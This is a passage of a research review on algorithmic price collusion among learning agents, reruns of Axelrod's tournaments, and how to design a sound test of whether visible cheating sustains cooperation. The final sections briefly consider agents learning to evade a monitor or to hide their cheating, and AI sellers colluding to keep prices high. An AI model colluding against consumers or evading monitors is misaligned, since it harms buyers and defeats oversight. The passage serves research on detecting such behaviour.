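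Defecting alone would earn 4, but each learner's estimate for defection is stuck at about 1.47, which it learned while both were defecting. One lone defection would raise the estimate only to about 1.72. Raising it above 3 would take about nine, which may never happen if the learners have almost stopped exploring. They cooperate without any threat of punishment, because neither has learned that defecting alone earns more.

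*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) calls this kind of process "spontaneous coupling" and proves that it can sustain high prices without rewards or punishments. The effect disappears if the algorithms explore carefully or estimate what their other options would have earned.

*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) argues that Calvano and colleagues' results have a similar cause. Learners first estimate the value of each price while their rivals are also experimenting, and these estimates can persist after everyone stops experimenting. Lambin reports that high prices appear in the same market even when the learners have no memory, so high prices there don't require punishment. Calvano and colleagues had also found gains above the competitive level without memory but considered them too small to matter, so the disagreement may partly be about how high a price has to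 be to matter.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) reply to related criticism in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*. They attribute the difference to exploration and maintain that algorithms that explore at random, as theirs did, learn genuine collusion.

### What newer experiments found

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the 2020 experiment with 1,024 pairs of Q-learners. On average, prices settled about 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A forced one-period cut lowered the rival's price in 1,013 pairs and was unprofitable in 946, or 92%, much as in the original. The researchers then switched learning off and ran further tests:

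| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to raise its price for one period | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Pair each seller with a program that charges a high price until the seller undercuts it, then competes forever | 77% of sellers undercut it within four periods |
| Calculate the most profitable way to cheat each seller's own partner | Discounted profits rose by 17.5% on average |
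| Pair sellers from different runs | Prices fell from 67% of the way to the monopoly price to 13% |

The response to a price rise is not decisive by itself, because a punishment strategy could react to any departure from the usual prices. The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it first appeared. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 possible situations eventually led to the same final prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found this property in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as a way to restart cooperation after a punishment.

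The profit from cheating is harder to reconcile with deterrence. In the original test, the seller forced to cheat went back to its learned strategy after one period, and that strategy often kept its own price low too, which caused part of its loss. A seller that planned its whole response could usually profit, and both sellers were already doing as well as they could in only one pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may still discourage simple price cuts, but conclude that prices stay high because the sellers never try the kind of cheating that would be profitable.

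Their training differed from the original in its length and regular restarts, so they also trained five pairs under the original stopping rule. The one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best cheating plan still gained 10.4% on average. With only five pairs, the lower bound on the share for which the cut is unprofitable is 55%, so this check is much weaker evidence than the main experiment.

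One of their statistical tests also counts repeated measurements as independent. They disturbed each pair from five starting points and compared all 5,120 trials with trials of randomly generated strategies. If every situation leads a pair to the same prices, all five trials must succeed, so the other four add almost nothing to the first. The difference, 99% against 70%, is large enough that the conclusion would still hold.

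Frick's experiment used a newer learning method, soft actor-critic, whose agents can choose any price in a range and apply what they learn about one price to similar ones. They learned in about 50,000 periods, compared with around a million for Q-learners. Across 100 random seeds, the profit gain ranged from 10% to 60% and averaged about 30%. A researcher who ran only one seed could have reported either almost full competition or substantial collusion.

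A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests, and when it was profitable, the gain was at most about 1%. But 41% of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so an unprofitable cut does not show that punishment is sustaining high prices. Another algorithm that Frick tried reached profit gains above 80% within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally. It would look like the most cooperative agent in self-play, yet any rival could undercut it without being punished.

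### Unfamiliar partners

Calvano and colleagues also tested cross-play by pairing sellers from different sessions and letting them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% but then rose again, and learning finished in less than a tenth of the original time. In the version with hidden outputs, the gain fell from 75% to about 40%, then passed 60% within a few thousand periods. With learning off, as in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's test, the gain does not recover. Cooperation in the original pairs therefore depended on how the partners had adjusted to each other, but agents that keep learning can establish cooperation with a new partner.

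All these partners used the same learning method, and a high score in self-play is a poor guide to how an agent will do against a different algorithm or a person. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a test in which a faster deep-learning agent exploited an ordinary Q-learner instead of colluding with it. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), outcomes varied greatly when algorithms played against people, because people chose many different strategies.

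### Axelrod's tournaments

Even in a tournament with many different strategies, the results depend on who enters. Suppose tit-for-tat, an unconditional defector and an unconditional cooperator play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each entrant plays every other entrant and a copy of itself. The table shows the total score for one entrant of each type.

| Entrants | Tit-for-tat | Defector | Cooperator |
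|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 69 | 63 | 60 |
| Two more cooperators | 129 | 143 | 120 |
| Two more tit-for-tat players | 129 | 89 | 120 |

Tit-for-tat wins the first and third tournaments, but the defector wins the second because it has more victims. No strategy has changed.

Robert Axelrod organised two tournaments of this kind, and tit-for-tat won both. The first attracted 14 entries and the second had 63 strategies. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving program code from the second and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of these reruns, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. Axelrod's published result came from a single run, and another random seed could have produced a different winner.

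Tit-for-tat also benefited from cooperative opponents. Many people who entered the second tournament knew it had won the first and designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. On average, the entrants cooperated 75% of the time.

Knight and colleagues then reversed 1% of moves at random. Average cooperation fell to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. In their tournament of 272 strategies without such errors, programs trained by computer took most of the top places. Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the highest of the original entries.

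Small changes to the set of entrants had less effect. Knight and colleagues added every possible group of one to four programs from a library of 209, and tit-for-tat won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments, depending on the size of the group. The researchers calculated all of these more than 78 million tournaments from the same set of matches, so the results show how the choice of entrants affects the winner but are not independent repeats. The win rates cannot be compared directly with the 63% from the reruns, because each score in these tournaments was an average over 250 repetitions, which removes much of the luck.

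### A sound test of visible cheating

A convincing test has to rule out several other explanations for cooperation.

| Part of the test | What the experimenter does | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Matched hidden condition | Uses the same agents and game, but hides who cheated | Something other than visibility caused the cooperation |
| Many seeds | Repeats both conditions from many random starting points | A lucky run produced the difference |
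| Forced defection | Makes a cooperative agent defect and records how others respond | The agents cooperate with anyone, whatever it does |
| Separately trained partners | Pairs agents from different runs, and then agents built differently | Cooperation depends on a convention that the agents developed together |
| Invading defector that can learn | Adds an agent that searches for a profitable way to cheat | Cooperation lasts only because no agent has discovered how to exploit it |
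| Measured detection errors | Checks the monitor's flags against known acts | The result reflects missed cheating or false alarms, not how agents respond to accurate information |
| Independent record of cheating | Logs every act and keeps the log out of the agents' rewards | Agents cheat as often as before but hide it better |

Calzolari and colleagues' results show that removing information can make a game easier to learn. In the hidden condition, the experimenter could therefore shuffle the names in the record of past acts rather than delete it, keeping its size and format the same. Agents would then have as much to process in both conditions, but only the unshuffled record would identify the cheats. With language models, the prompts should also use the same wording, so that one group doesn't read more about reputation than the other.

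The experimenter should force the defection in both conditions. If other agents respond the same way when they cannot know who defected, they are not using the information that visibility provides. The experimenter should also force an unusually generous act, since an agent that reacts to this as it does to cheating may just be responding to anything unexpected. For Q-learners, the experimenter can also calculate the best way to cheat, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did.

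Cross-play should start with learning switched off, to show how agents behave with a new partner before adapting, and then continue with learning on, to show whether they can rebuild cooperation. Agents from 20 runs can form 190 pairings between runs, but these pairings are not independent because each run appears in 19 of them. The analysis has to account for this and treat the sample as 20 runs.

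An invader needs enough time to learn when to cheat. The learned deviator in Diplomacy did best by keeping its agreements until late in the game, a strategy that a fixed defector would have missed. The experimenter should also add a cooperative newcomer in separate runs, because any new arrival can disturb established agents. In Calvano and colleagues' market, random entry and exit by another seller lowered the average profit gain to less than 60%, although that seller was not designed to cheat. If cooperation falls much more with the defector than with the cooperative newcomer, cheating is the likely cause.

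The experimenter should measure the monitor's errors before training and again at the end, when agents may have learned to avoid it. By the earlier formula, a monitor that flags none of 59 cooperative acts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 5%, and the uncertainty is greater if the acts come from only a few runs.

After the invader arrives, the run should continue for a period fixed in advance, preferably several times longer than cooperation took to develop. The main results would be the share of runs in each condition where agents still cooperate at the end, according to the independent record, and whether the invader earned more than the agents it tried to exploit.
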